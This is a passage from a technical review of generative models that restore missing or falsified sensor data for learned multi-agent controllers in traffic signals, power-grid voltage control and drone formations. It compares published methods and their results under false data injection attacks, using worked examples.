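$$Q_{tot} = f\big(Q_1(o_1,a_1), \dots, Q_4(o_4,a_4)\big)$$

QMIX, a method of this kind that they cite, requires that $f$ never falls when one of the individual values rises. Each signal can then pick the action with its highest individual value, and together these actions also give the highest group value.

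For example, take two signals and $f = -(Q_1^2 + Q_2^2)/100$, which meets the requirement as long as the values are negative. The northwest signal has a value of −30 for north–south and −40 for east–west. The northeast signal has −50 for north–south and −20 for east–west. If each picks its own best action, the group value is −13, which is higher than the −20, −34 and −41 from the other three combinations. A nonlinear function can also penalise one very long queue more than two moderate ones. Two values of −30 give −18, while −10 and −50 give −26, although both pairs add up to −60.

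In simulations, the complete system significantly reduced travel times and kept traffic flow high and stable. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) classes its controller as decentralised and based on deep Q-networks, the neural-network form of Q-learning. Travel time depends on cooperation between signals as well as on the recovered data, so it does not measure the GAN's accuracy.

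*A graph deep reinforcement learning traffic signal control for multiple intersections* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) deals with readings that are actually missing, and is also a defence against faults rather than an attacker. According to *A Survey of Generative AI for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2023, since updated), it estimates the agents' states with a Wasserstein GAN and outperformed the methods it was compared with.

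A falsified count would probably do more damage in these systems than a lost one, because the generator treats the local data as correct and produces a network state to match. If an attacker lowers the northwest count from 12 to 2, the generator may reconstruct light traffic at all four intersections. The northwest signal would then have a wrong estimate for the whole block, including the three intersections whose cameras work.

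### How a diffusion model restores readings

*Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold Against MARL-Based Traffic Signal Control System* (2024) showed in simulation that a limited number of well-timed attacks can significantly reduce the performance of cooperating signals. *DiffLight* (2024) applied a diffusion model to signal control, but only for missing data. In *RobustLight*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to attacks. They placed a diffusion model in front of an existing signal controller, which they left unchanged, and used one algorithm for noisy readings and another for missing ones. The diffusion model trains while the signals operate. They report that it improved performance by up to 50.43 per cent compared with no recovery.

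Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed *MDRC*, a faster successor to the earlier method by the same first author. It also denoises readings and fills gaps. The steps below are MDRC's.

The network first learns from recorded traffic. The training program adds random noise to a recorded state, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy state, the preceding states and the last signal action. In operation, denoising repeats three steps:

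1. The network estimates how much of the current state is noise.
2. The program subtracts all of that noise, which gives a first guess at the true state.
3. It adds a smaller amount of the noise back and returns to the first step, so that the network can correct its estimate.

In the version without extra randomness, one round is

$$\hat{s} = \frac{s^{j} - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_j}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_j}}, \qquad s^{j-1} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{j-1}}\,\hat{s} + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_{j-1}}\,\epsilon$$

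where $s^j$ is the state with $j$ rounds to go, $\epsilon$ the estimated noise and $\hat{s}$ the guess. The number $\bar{\alpha}_j$ sets how much of the state counts as signal and rises towards 1 as the rounds proceed.

Suppose the controller receives a count of 6 vehicles, written as 0.6 in units of ten, and the network estimates the noise at −0.6. With $\bar{\alpha}_j = 0.64$, the guess at the true count is (0.6 + 0.36)/0.8 = 1.2, or 12 vehicles. With $\bar{\alpha}_{j-1} = 0.81$, the next round starts from 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.44 × 0.6, or about 0.82. If the network had estimated no noise, the guess would have been 0.75, or seven to eight vehicles. The quality of the repair therefore depends on how well the network can infer the error in this reading from the other readings and the recent past.

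For gaps, MDRC uses a procedure called repainting. It needs a mask $m$, which is a list with a 1 for every reading that arrived and a 0 for every reading that did not. Each round has four steps:

1. The program takes the readings that arrived and adds the amount of noise that suits the current round.
2. The network denoises its current guess for the missing readings.
3. The program combines the two according to the mask: $s^{j-1} = m \odot s^{j-1}_{known} + (1-m) \odot s^{j-1}_{unknown}$, where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry.
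4. It adds a little noise to the combined state and repeats the round several times before moving on, so that the missing values can adjust to the known ones.

This procedure holds the known readings fixed, whereas denoising can shift every reading in the state, including the accurate ones.

### A gap has a label and a false reading does not

Imputation is easier than purification because the mask already shows which readings to replace. If up to three of 12 readings may be false, there are 299 possible combinations of false readings, including none, whereas a mask identifies the exact combination of missing readings.

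For example, the road between the northwest and northeast intersections, which has no side roads, could have three detectors, one at each end and one in the middle. In slow, steady traffic, all three count the same number of vehicles per minute. The true number is 18. A simple recovery model has learned that the counts agree, so it sets all three to the average of the readings it accepts, which minimises the total squared difference from those readings.

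| What happens | Northwest | Middle | Northeast | Reading excluded | Recovered count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast detector fails | 18 | 18 | none | Northeast | 18 |
| Attacker changes the northeast count | 18 | 18 | 6 | None | 14 |
| Same attack, correctly detected | 18 | 18 | 6 | Northeast | 18 |
| Same attack, wrong detector blamed | 18 | 18 | 6 | Northwest | 12 |
| Same attack while the middle detector is out | 18 | none | 6 | Middle | 12 |

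Once the system has correctly identified the false count, it can treat that count as missing, and the first and third rows give the same result. If it hasn't, the repair lowers two accurate counts and leaves the estimate for the road four vehicles too low. Flagging the wrong detector gives a worse result than flagging none. The median, which minimises the total absolute difference from the three counts, would work better here because the median of 18, 18 and 6 is 18. But it fails as soon as the attacker controls two of the three detectors.

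The last row combines a missing count with a falsified one. The system can detect the gap, but the missing count was the one that could have shown whether 18 or 6 was right. The remaining counts give no reason to prefer 18 over 6. If the system only fills the gap, as repainting does, it keeps both numbers and inserts a value between them. An attacker who can falsify only one detector may therefore gain by jamming another, even though the jamming is easy to notice.

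MDRC's network also uses recent states, which can reveal a sudden fall in the vehicle count from 18 to 6. The attacker can respond by lowering the count by one vehicle a minute, so that no single change stands out.

MDRC assumes that a separate detector has already flagged the observation as unreliable, and in the main experiments it repairs every attacked observation directly. In another test, Li, Liu and colleagues disabled half the sensor channels and varied the share of these that the detector found. The undetected channels stayed at zero, which a controller cannot distinguish from an empty road, so a lost reading that goes undetected is a kind of falsified reading.

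| Road network | No recovery | Detector finds 60% of the gaps | Detector finds 80% of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan | 704 s | 485 s | 386 s |
| Hangzhou, model trained on Jinan only | 667 s | 602 s | 547 s |
| Hangzhou, after adjustment to local data | 667 s | 585 s | 536 s |

The figures are average travel times. Recovery shortened them even when the detector missed 40 per cent of the gaps, but in Jinan it shortened them by about 100 seconds more when the detector missed only 20 per cent. Each setting had only three trials, and the Jinan results without recovery varied widely, with a standard deviation of 200 seconds. The detector never raised a false alarm in this test, so the harm MDRC does by mistakenly replacing an accurate reading is still unknown.

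### Travel times under attack and with missing sensors

The MDRC experiments tested both MDRC and RobustLight under the same conditions. They used seven traffic datasets from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York in the simulator CityFlow. The road networks had 12, 16 and 192 intersections, and each simulation covered one hour. The attacker could alter the observations but not the controllers, the rewards or the training data.

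Two of the four attacks add random noise to the readings, either Gaussian or uniform over a fixed range. The other two choose their changes by querying the controller. MAD searches for the false observation that most changes the controller's choice of action, and MinQ for the one that leads to the lowest estimated value. The documentation MJLee00 published with RobustLight's code lists the same four types and a separate setting for missing data. Both query-based attacks target the controller and ignore the recovery model, so they do not test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

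The table gives average travel times in seconds for one of the Jinan datasets, at the stronger of two noise levels. Advanced-CoLight is a learned controller that combines data from several intersections. Advanced-MaxPressure follows a rule based on queue lengths, without learning. Under a fixed timetable, which uses no sensors, the average travel time is 428 seconds.

| Disturbance | Advanced-CoLight alone | With RobustLight | With MDRC | Advanced-MaxPressure alone |
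|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 329 | 346 | 282 | 290 |
| Uniform noise | 497 | 389 | 330 | 321 |
| MAD attack | 495 | 305 | 287 | not tested |
| MinQ attack | 521 | 388 | 286 | not tested |
| West sensor missing | 343 | 310 | 308 | 352 |
| West and east sensors missing | 699 | 539 | 649 | 1,060 |

RobustLight reduced travel times considerably under the two query-based attacks, but under Gaussian noise it made travel slower than with no recovery. MDRC's travel times were on average 6.77 per cent lower than RobustLight's across the comparisons with noise and attacks, and 12.75 per cent lower with missing sensors. RobustLight was faster in some cases, for example by 110 seconds with two sensors missing in this dataset.

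The choice of controller mattered as much as the recovery. Under both kinds of random noise, the rule-based controller without any defence beat the learned controller with RobustLight, but it did far worse than the learned one when two sensors were missing. This is probably because random errors partly cancel out over time, while a missing sensor reads zero at every step, so a rule that serves the longest queues keeps passing over the roads that sensor covers. With two sensors missing, MDRC cut the rule-based controller's time from 1,060 to 432 seconds, and RobustLight cut it to 610.

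Even 432 seconds is slightly slower than the fixed timetable. With two sensors missing, the learned controller beat the timetable on only two of the five Jinan and Hangzhou datasets when it used RobustLight, and on four when it used MDRC. A city that knows it has lost half its sensors might therefore be wise to switch to a timetable temporarily, but it is much less certain to notice the problem when readings are falsified.

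These comparisons show that a generative model can restore the traffic readings of many signals well enough to reduce delays, but none includes a GAN, so they do not show whether a GAN would do better or worse than a diffusion model. The noise attacks also differ from the falsified counts in the example above. The noise can alter every reading in the observation at once, up to a set limit, whereas an attacker with access to one camera may change only one count, but by a large amount.

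### When a poor repair affects the neighbours

A version of MDRC trained only on data from Jinan and Hangzhou did worse than RobustLight on one New York dataset when a quarter of the readings were missing. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that the controller is the cause, because it combines data from many intersections. If several intersections have badly repaired readings, the errors also affect neighbouring signals and add to the congestion. Controllers that use only local data would not spread errors this way.

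After adjustment to data from one New York dataset, MDRC reduced average travel time there to 1,091 seconds, compared with 1,119 without recovery and 1,099 with RobustLight. These gains are much smaller than those in the Chinese cities. In the other New York dataset, RobustLight increased travel time from 1,321 to 1,377 seconds when readings were missing.

A recovery model must also be fitted to local traffic. RobustLight requires a separate model for each city. With a model from another city, the average travel time in Jinan under Gaussian noise was 424 seconds, compared with 317 for the same controller without recovery. MDRC instead starts from a model trained on several cities and adjusts it with as few as 100 local samples, which reduced the time to 286 seconds.

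### Speed and a test with real sensors

Li, Liu and colleagues timed both methods on two datasets. RobustLight took between 0.13 and 1.5 seconds to recover the readings, and MDRC took between 0.03 and 0.16 seconds. Both are fast enough for signals that act every five seconds. RobustLight would be too slow for a controller that acts every second, because it took more than a second under both query-based attacks and, in Hangzhou, also with missing sensors. MDRC is faster mostly because its sampling method skips many of the denoising steps.

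MDRC's developers also tested it on measurements from a real intersection. They took one hour of data from 12 detector channels, removed half of the channels and had the model reconstruct them from the remaining channels, the four preceding states and the previous signal phase. The reconstruction was closer to the true measurements than the incomplete input was, and adjusting the model to local data reduced the error further.

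In a separate test, they connected four roadside radars, a server and a commercial signal controller and ran them for just over nine hours. The system had a decision ready in 99.79 per cent of 32,389 cycles and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. They estimate that processing took about 38 milliseconds per cycle. The test used one intersection and included no attacks, so it shows that such a system can run on real equipment but not that it can defend a network of signals.

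### Learning to act with gaps

In *HALight*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents to control signals without recovering missing readings. When some lanes have no readings, the agents use extra information from the adjacent intersections. The researchers point out that a separate reconstruction step adds processing before every decision. Some gaps are also permanent. For example, the roadside units that communicate with electronic toll tags may cover certain lanes poorly, so there may never be complete local data to train a recovery model.

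HALight performed better than other learned controllers on two real road networks in Hangzhou, with varying amounts of traffic and missing data. It has no generator whose mistakes could mislead the controller. But its agents depend on messages from their neighbours, which an attacker could also alter, and Hu and colleagues studied missing readings rather than false ones.

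## Missing and false data in power grids

Power grids also have permanent gaps in their data, because the utility usually cannot tell how much power its customers' solar panels produce. Bu, Dehghanpour and colleagues explain in *Disaggregating Customer-Level Behind-the-Meter PV Generation Using Smart Meter Data and Solar Exemplars* that most rooftop panels sit behind the customer's meter, which records only net demand, or consumption minus solar output. A home that uses 5 kilowatts while its panels produce 4 looks the same as a home without panels that uses 1. But if a cloud covers the panels, the first home's net demand jumps to 5 kilowatts while the second's stays at 1.

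*Multi-Agent Voltage Control in Distribution Systems using GAN-DRL-based Approach* (Hossain, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) uses a GAN to estimate this hidden solar output for a team of learning agents that control the grid's voltage. The work comes mainly from the University of Nevada, Reno, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. It involves no attacker, because the solar data are missing rather than falsified.

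### Controlling voltage with solar inverters

Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, and the standard range in the United States is 0.95 to 1.05. Solar panels raise the local voltage when they feed power into the grid, and it falls again when a cloud passes. Each installation has an inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into alternating current. The inverter can also supply or absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. Supplying it raises the local voltage, and absorbing it does the opposite. Engineers call this Volt-VAR control, after the volt and the unit of reactive power.

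An inverter's capacity for reactive power depends on how much ordinary (active) power it is delivering. Rafy, Hasan and Srivastava (2026), in *DynaTrust-VVC*, give the limit as

$$\bar{q} = \sqrt{s^2 - p^2}$$

where $s$ is the inverter's rating and $p$ its active power. An inverter with a rating of 5 can absorb 4 units of reactive power while it delivers 3 units of active power, but only 3 while it delivers 4. Strong sunshine therefore raises the voltage and at the same time leaves the inverter less room to lower it.

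Under droop control, the usual fixed rule, each inverter responds only to the voltage at its own connection. The further this voltage is above the target, the more reactive power the inverter absorbs. The rule needs no communication, but it does not coordinate the inverters, so some of their capacity may go unused.

Hossain and colleagues replace the rule with centralised training and decentralised execution. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Volt-VAR Control in Active Distribution Grids*, which describes a forerunner of the system, combines local policy networks with central critic networks and trains them on historical data, without a model of the grid. The learning algorithm is a multi-agent form of soft actor-critic. *Soft Actor Critic Based Volt-VAR Co-optimization in Active Distribution Grids*, an earlier paper from the Nevada group, uses the single-agent form, in which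 the critic learns to match the target

$$y = r + \gamma \Big[ \min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s') \Big]$$

This resembles the Q-learning update, with two changes. The algorithm keeps two value estimates and uses the lower one, which limits the effect of an over-optimistic estimate. The last term adds a bonus for varied actions. If the reward is 20, the two estimates are 100 and 90, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is about 109 plus a small bonus for variety. In the single-agent paper, the agent gains 20 points when every voltage is within the standard range and loses 5 to 20 points when one is not. It also loses points for wasted power and higher operating costs.

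After training, a single central controller could in principle run all the inverters. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, lists drawbacks of this approach besides poor scaling: the controller takes longer to compute decisions, and its failure can bring down the whole system.

### Estimating solar output that nobody measures

A GAN for imputation usually trains on complete records. The training program hides some known values, the generator estimates them from the rest, and the discriminator learns to tell the estimates from recorded values. Hossain and colleagues train their agents on recorded solar output and the GAN's estimates. Policies trained on these inputs also need them in operation, so a consistent error in the estimates can distort both what the agents learn and how they later act.

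Hossain and colleagues tested their system on a modified IEEE 34-bus feeder, a standard model of a distribution line with 34 connection points (buses). They compared it with no control, droop control, a genetic algorithm, a single central agent, and a similar team of agents that received no data on solar generation or load. The team that had this data achieved a better voltage profile and lower power losses across different levels of demand and sunshine.

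This supports giving the agents more data, but it does not isolate the GAN's contribution, because the other team also lacked load data. Comparing the GAN's estimates with a simple guess, such as the average output at that time of day, would be more informative.

The single-agent paper gives some reason to expect that solar estimates help only modestly where voltage readings are plentiful. Its agent received the voltage at every node and the total power loss, but no solar data. On a version of the same feeder with nine solar inverters, the agent kept the lowest voltage close to 1.0, compared with below 0.93 without control. It also controlled four battery systems, which made the task easier. Agents that observe only their own part of the feeder probably gain more from solar estimates.

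State estimation can also deal with unmeasured parts of a grid, without a GAN. *High-Speed Voltage Control in Active Distribution Systems with Smart Inverter Coordination* (2023) uses a fast state estimator to infer the condition of the whole feeder from limited measurements. A reinforcement-learning controller works from these estimates alone. It performed well on a modified 34-node feeder.

### False readings in learned microgrid control

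Two studies of microgrids, small grids that can run on their own, tested learned voltage controllers against an attacker. Neither includes a GAN. Shereen, Kazari and Dán, in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, simulated a 380-volt microgrid with four generators. Each generator has an agent that observes only that generator's voltage and frequency, at the current and previous time steps, and sets a target voltage 200 times a second. The attacker can shift voltage readings by up to 38 volts and frequency readings by up to 0.6 hertz, and uses reinforcement learning to find the shifts that do the most harm.

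The researchers compared two equation-based controllers with agents trained using two learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. One equation-based controller uses readings from neighbouring generators. The other is designed to discard neighbours' readings that are too high or too low, but the microgrid has too few communication links for this, so the controller in effect uses only local readings. The researchers also tested attacks developed against one controller on the other three. The table shows the average maximum voltage deviation, as a fraction of nominal voltage, when the attacker could alter all four generators' readings.

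| Voltage controller | Attack developed against this controller | Worst of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Equations, with neighbours' readings | 0.166 | 0.169 |
| Equations, local readings only | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Agents trained with PPO | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| Agents trained with A2C | 0.068 | 0.089 |

The learned controllers were more robust. The worst attack moved the voltage by about 25 volts with PPO and 64 volts with the first equation-based controller. The learned controllers ignore their neighbours' readings, but this explains only part of the difference, because the voltage still deviated twice as much with the equation-based controller that used local readings as with PPO. Shereen and colleagues attribute the difference to the learned controllers' more random behaviour, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn what works.

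An attack developed against the PPO agents moved the voltage by 0.048, just inside the usual tolerance of 0.05. An attack developed against an equation-based controller pushed the voltage outside that tolerance when used on the PPO agents. An attacker therefore does not need to know which controller the operator uses, and testing a controller only against an attack developed for it can make it look safer than it is. In almost all cases, altering the readings of two generators did nearly as much damage as altering all four, so a defence that cleans only some of the agents' readings may achieve little.

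Taher and Sarwat (2026), in *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, tested agents that control voltage in a 14-bus microgrid with six energy sources. The agents cooperate through shared measurements, messages and rewards. They controlled the voltage satisfactorily in normal operation, but false measurements disrupted their coordination and made the system unstable. An attack that changed the target voltages at the inverters had the same effect. A GAN that cleans measurements could not stop this second attack, because the attack happens after the agents have chosen their actions.

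The two results are compatible. Shereen and colleagues found learned controllers more robust than the equation-based alternatives, but that does not make them safe. The agents in their study also shared no data through which an error could spread.

GANs can also help attackers. *False Data Injection Attacks on Data-Driven Algorithms in Smart Grids* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) use them to produce false grid data that are hard to distinguish from normal measurements.

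### Training a detector against a learning adversary

*Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection* (Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly, 2024) presents a grid defence that does not use a GAN. Two agents train against each other in a simulated ten-bus grid. The adversary tampers with the inverters, and the defender has to decide whether an attack is under way and at which bus. The inverters follow a fixed rule and do not learn.

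In Chen and colleagues' attack, unlike the others in this section, the adversary falsifies a control setting rather than a sensor reading. Each inverter adjusts its active power in proportion to the local frequency deviation, and the setting determines how strongly it responds. The adversary changes this setting at one inverter at a time. Chen and colleagues still call this false data injection.

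The defender uses two networks. Every 0.06 seconds, one predicts the state of the grid from the five preceding steps, and the other uses the prediction error to name the attacked bus or report no attack. The defender gains points for a correct answer and loses the same number for a wrong one. The adversary receives a reward for disturbing the frequency and a penalty when the defender identifies the right bus.

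For comparison, the researchers trained an identical classifier in advance on randomly generated attacks. Against the learning adversary, its accuracy ranged from 36 to 61 per cent over five training runs. The defender trained with the adversary scored between 63 and 77 per cent and did better in every run. The adversary had no information about the pre-trained classifier's training data, so even an attacker who is not trying to evade a detector may produce attacks it does not recognise.

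The advantage disappeared against a simpler attack that the adversary had rarely used, in which the attacker held one harmful setting for the whole five seconds. Against this attack, the classifier trained in advance did better at every bus except bus 6, which the adversary had often targeted during training. The defender had learned little about attacks it had not faced. This comparison uses the most successful of the five training runs, so the others may have done worse.

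Chen and colleagues then initialised the defender with the pretrained classifier and trained it further against a new adversary. The defender now matched or beat the original classifier on the constant attack. However, this attack is close to those in the classifier's original training data, so the result mostly shows that the defender retained what the classifier had learned. It provides little evidence about attacks unfamiliar to both models.

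The new adversary's attacks also disturbed the frequency about half as much as before, but the defender identified only 33 to 46 per cent of them correctly, compared with 12 to 33 per cent for the original classifier. A detector may therefore catch fewer attacks because it has forced the attacker to use weaker ones. The percentages also combine missed attacks, wrong locations and false alarms, which have different consequences for an operator.

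### Using the imputation GAN as a defence

Hossain and colleagues' GAN, like the one for traffic signals, may accept a false reading and base its other estimates on it. Suppose the voltage at the end of a feeder is 1.00 without solar power. Each kilowatt of solar output raises it by 0.002, and each unit of reactive power that an inverter absorbs lowers it by the same amount. One metered roof produces 10 kilowatts, and the GAN has learned that the unmetered roofs nearby together produce twice as much. The total of 30 kilowatts would raise the voltage to 1.06, so an agent with a target of 1.02 absorbs 20 units.

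The table shows what happens if an attacker changes the metered reading from 10 to 4 and the agent relies on the solar figures alone.

| Case | Metered roof | Estimate for the other roofs | Reactive power absorbed | Actual voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 20 | 20 | 1.020 |
| Attack, estimate unaffected | 4 | 20 | 14 | 1.032 |
| Attack, GAN uses the false reading | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1.056 |

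The false reading alone would have left the voltage within the limits. The GAN increased the error from 6 to 18 kilowatts, which pushed the voltage above the limit of 1.05. The agent could detect the attack by comparing the measured voltage of 1.056 with the 1.02 it expected. To hide the attack, the attacker would have to falsify the voltage reading as well.

The GAN could also check the readings that do arrive. The system would hide each reading in turn, estimate it from the others and raise an alarm if the two values differed too much. If three neighbouring roofs normally produce the same amount but their readings are 10, 10 and 4 kilowatts, the system would estimate 10 for the third and could use that instead of the 4. But a shadow on the third roof would produce the same readings, and replacing a true 4 with 10 would make the agent absorb too much reactive power. Hossain and colleagues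 designed their system partly for shaded panels, so false alarms could be common just when the agents need accurate data.

*Detection and Imputation based Two-Stage Denoising Diffusion Power System Measurement Recovery* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses one diffusion model to detect and correct manipulated grid measurements and another to fill in missing ones. In simulations, the system recovered measurements accurately and was more robust than existing reconstruction networks. The study includes an attacker but no learning agents. Pei and colleagues also cite an earlier GAN that generated replacements for compromised values, so a GAN can also make such corrections. However, their method assumes that attacks and data losses do not happen at the same time, which is false where solar output behind the meter is always missing.

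### An experiment that would settle the question

*DynaTrust-VVC* is a good model for controlled comparison. Rafy and colleagues simulated ten solar inverters on a 123-bus feeder and attacked their voltage readings for four hours. The inverters exchange data with their neighbours but follow fixed rules. For each defended run, the researchers repeated the same day twice with the same random seed, once without an attack and once with an attack but no defence, so they could measure how much of the damage the defence prevented.

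Each inverter in the system scores its own readings with a small autoencoder and exchanges information with three neighbours. It also predicts each neighbour's voltage change from the reported changes in power. If the reported voltage change does not match the prediction, the inverter immediately lowers that neighbour's trust score, which then recovers slowly. For example, if a neighbour falsely reports a sudden voltage drop of 0.035 when the predicted change is zero, its trust score falls from 1 to about 0.22 and takes almost six hours to regain half of the loss.

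When three inverters reported the same false drop, a version with fixed trust never detected the attack, because the false readings confirmed one another. The version with changing trust detected it after one minute in all 27 runs, but the defence reduced the damage by only about 3 per cent. Both versions almost completely failed to detect a slowly growing error and a replay of old readings, and the full defence increased the damage from the replay attack by 24 per cent. During genuine drops in solar output, it wrongly flagged about one of the ten inverters at any given minute.

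A test of the imputation GAN therefore has to measure the effect on the grid as well as detection. It could use the 34-bus feeder, the trained agents and these runs, all for the same days and random seeds:

| Solar data | Attack | What the GAN receives | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | No | GAN switched off | Best achievable control |
| Partly missing | No | The remaining readings | Cost of imputation errors |
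| Partly missing | Yes | All readings, including false ones | Whether the GAN spreads the false data |
| Partly missing | Yes | Only readings that the experimenter knows to be true | Best result the GAN could achieve with perfect detection |
| Partly missing | Yes | Only readings that a detector accepts | Benefit of a usable defence |
| Partly missing | No | Only readings that a detector accepts | Harm from false alarms |

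Tests should compare the GAN with a simple substitute, such as the last accepted reading, on the same runs. The attacker should alter readings the GAN relies on, and a further set of runs should let the attacker adapt to the GAN and the detector. Voltage violations alone may be too coarse a measure, because in the tests by Rafy and colleagues more than 99 per cent of buses stayed within the limits on average, even without a defence. Measuring power losses and the agents' rewards would reveal smaller effects.

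The run with perfect detection is worth doing early because it needs no detector. If the GAN does no better in that run than reusing the last accepted reading, improving the detector will not justify using the GAN.

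## Drone formations under false data injection

The GANs for traffic signals and power grids supply agents with data they lack. In March 2025, Wen and Feroskhan, engineers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, published *Practical Robust Formation Control for Nonlinear Multiagent Systems via Generative Adversarial Learning*. They instead use a GAN to make drones move as commanded even when wind or an attacker disturbs them.

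The researchers built a system with a GAN, several agents and a simulated attacker, and tested it on real drones. No part of it uses reinforcement learning, which they avoided because they consider its theoretical backing weak and because controllers trained in simulation often struggle in real flight. Instead, the GAN learns from a drone's responses to commands, and a fixed formula then keeps the drones in formation.

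### Why a linear model helps

A drone usually responds nonlinearly to commands. For example, doubling a command may not double the speed, and the same command may have different effects in different places. In a linear model, effects are proportional to inputs and add up, so engineers can calculate in advance whether an error will shrink or grow.

Feedback linearisation makes a nonlinear machine behave like a linear one by cancelling the nonlinear part of its response. Westenbroek, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Linearization for Uncertain Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, describe the basic method. Suppose a drone's velocity along one axis is $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $x$ is its position, $u$ the command, $f$ the drift without any command and $g$ the strength of the response. To reach a desired velocity $\eta$, the controller sends

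$$u = \frac{\eta - f(x)}{g(x)}$$

If a headwind pushes the drone back at 0.5 metres per second and each unit of command adds 2 metres per second, a desired velocity $\eta$ of 1 metre per second requires a command of 0.75. The drone then moves at exactly the desired velocity, which gives the simple linear model $\dot{x} = \eta$.

The cancellation is only as good as the model. Wen and Feroskhan therefore add an unknown disturbance $w_i$ and the effect of false data $\hat{\varrho}_i$ to the velocity of each drone $i$, and train a neural network to supply two corrections, $c$ and $d$:

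$$\dot{x}_i = f + g\,u_i + \hat{\varrho}_i + w_i, \qquad u_i = \frac{\eta_i - f}{g} + c(x_i) + d(x_i)\,\eta_i$$

In the example, false data that added 0.4 metres per second would make the drone move at 1.4. A correction of −0.2 to the command would bring it back to 1. Wen, Liu and colleagues had already used a GAN this way for single machines in *Recovering Robust Feedback Linearization With Generative Adversarial Networks for Uncertain High-Order Nonlinear Systems* (2024), and tested it on a servo mechanism.

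### What the generator and discriminator receive

During training, the generator, which is the network that produces the corrections, receives the drone's state and a randomly chosen desired velocity. The training program applies the resulting command to the drone or its model and records the pair of desired and actual velocities as the generated sample. The matching real sample is the pair that a perfectly linear drone would produce. If the desired velocity is 1 and the drone moves at 0.7, the generated sample is (1, 0.7) and the real one is (1, 1). The program can calculate all the real samples, so nobody has to record examples of good flying.

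The discriminator receives both pairs and gives each a score $D$. Training reduces these two losses in turn, averaged over all samples:

$$L_G = \big(D_{real} - D_{gen} - \varepsilon\big)^2, \qquad L_D = \big(D_{gen} - D_{real} - \varepsilon\big)^2$$

The discriminator is trained to score the generated pair higher than the real one by a margin $\varepsilon$, and the generator is trained to do the opposite. In the theoretical analysis, the discriminator is linear, so its score is a weighted sum of the two velocities. If both pairs have the same desired velocity, that term cancels and the difference in scores is a weight times the velocity error, here 0.3. Ordinary supervised learning could minimise the same error directly. The discriminator used for the flights has hidden layers and can make more complex comparisons.

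This GAN does not learn what normal data look like, so it cannot flag a false message. Its corrections also depend only on the drone's own state and desired velocity, which cannot be used to predict when a random attack will happen. Suppose false data add 0.4 metres per second in a random 2 per cent of the training samples. The correction with the smallest average squared error offsets only 0.008 metres per second, so the formation controller has to deal with the remaining 0.392 whenever an attack succeeds.

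### Holding the formation

Proportional-integral (PI) control reacts both to the current error and to the error accumulated over time. For drone $i$, the desired velocity is

$$\eta_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\Big(K_P\, e_{ij} + K_I \int_0^t e_{ij}\, d\tau\Big), \qquad e_{ij} = x_i - x_j - p_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the desired distance from drone $j$, $a_{ij}$ is positive if drone $i$ uses that drone's position and zero otherwise, and $K_P$ and $K_I$ are fixed numbers. The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the stability analysis includes it. Without it, a drone that was too far ahead would speed up.

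The PI controller sends the desired velocity to the trained generator, which helps turn it into a command for the drone. Along one axis, Wen and Feroskhan set $K_P$ to 5.33 and $K_I$ to 2.32. If a drone with one neighbour has been 0.1 metres too far ahead for one second, the controller sets a desired backward velocity of 0.533 + 0.232, or about 0.77 metres per second.

With only the proportional term of a PI controller, a constant push of 0.4 metres per second would leave the drone 0.075 metres out of place. The integral term keeps growing until it cancels the push, so a PI controller can remove the effect of some false data without a GAN.

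The controller cannot correct a false position report in the same way. If an attacker makes a neighbour appear 0.5 metres further forward than it is, the controller will drive the apparent error to zero and leave the drone 0.5 metres out of place. Wen and Feroskhan analyse a model that adds false data to a drone's velocity, so the model does not cover a constant error in reported position. In a separate simulation with attacks on sensors, they added observers, programs from earlier work that estimate a system's true state from its inputs and measurements.

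### What the proofs guarantee

The attack model limits the combined size of the false signals to a finite constant. At any moment, an attack on a given communication channel succeeds with a fixed probability. The attacker does not react to the defence. The proofs require bounded signals but do not establish how large an attack the formation can withstand.

One of the two theorems on GAN training assumes that the generator's output is a weighted sum of fixed, linearly independent functions and that the possible weights form a convex set. The squared velocity error then has a single minimum, so training cannot get stuck at a worse solution. Westenbroek and colleagues had already proved nearly the same result, with the error averaged over many states and desired velocities. The averaging matters because a single sample cannot determine ten weights. The minimum error can still be above zero,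 so even the best weights may leave much of an attack uncorrected.

The other theorem, on the contest between the two networks, states that the difference between real and generated samples remains bounded if the margin $\varepsilon$ is large enough. It also assumes that the best discriminator scores generated samples at least as high as real ones in total. This assumption is too weak for the published proof. If a drone is 0.3 metres per second too fast in one sample and 0.3 too slow in another, the total difference is zero and the assumption holds, but the quantity that should never increase can still increase. The proof works if the assumption holds for each sample separately, but with a linear discriminator and matching desired velocities, that would require the drone to be always too fast or always too slow.

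The analysis also assumes that training moves each generated sample directly, whereas real training changes the network's weights. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, point out that this difference makes GANs much harder to train in practice. They studied a related loss that also compares real and generated samples in pairs, and proved that training with it does not always converge. Adding a penalty on the discriminator's slope guarantees convergence, but only if training starts close to the solution.

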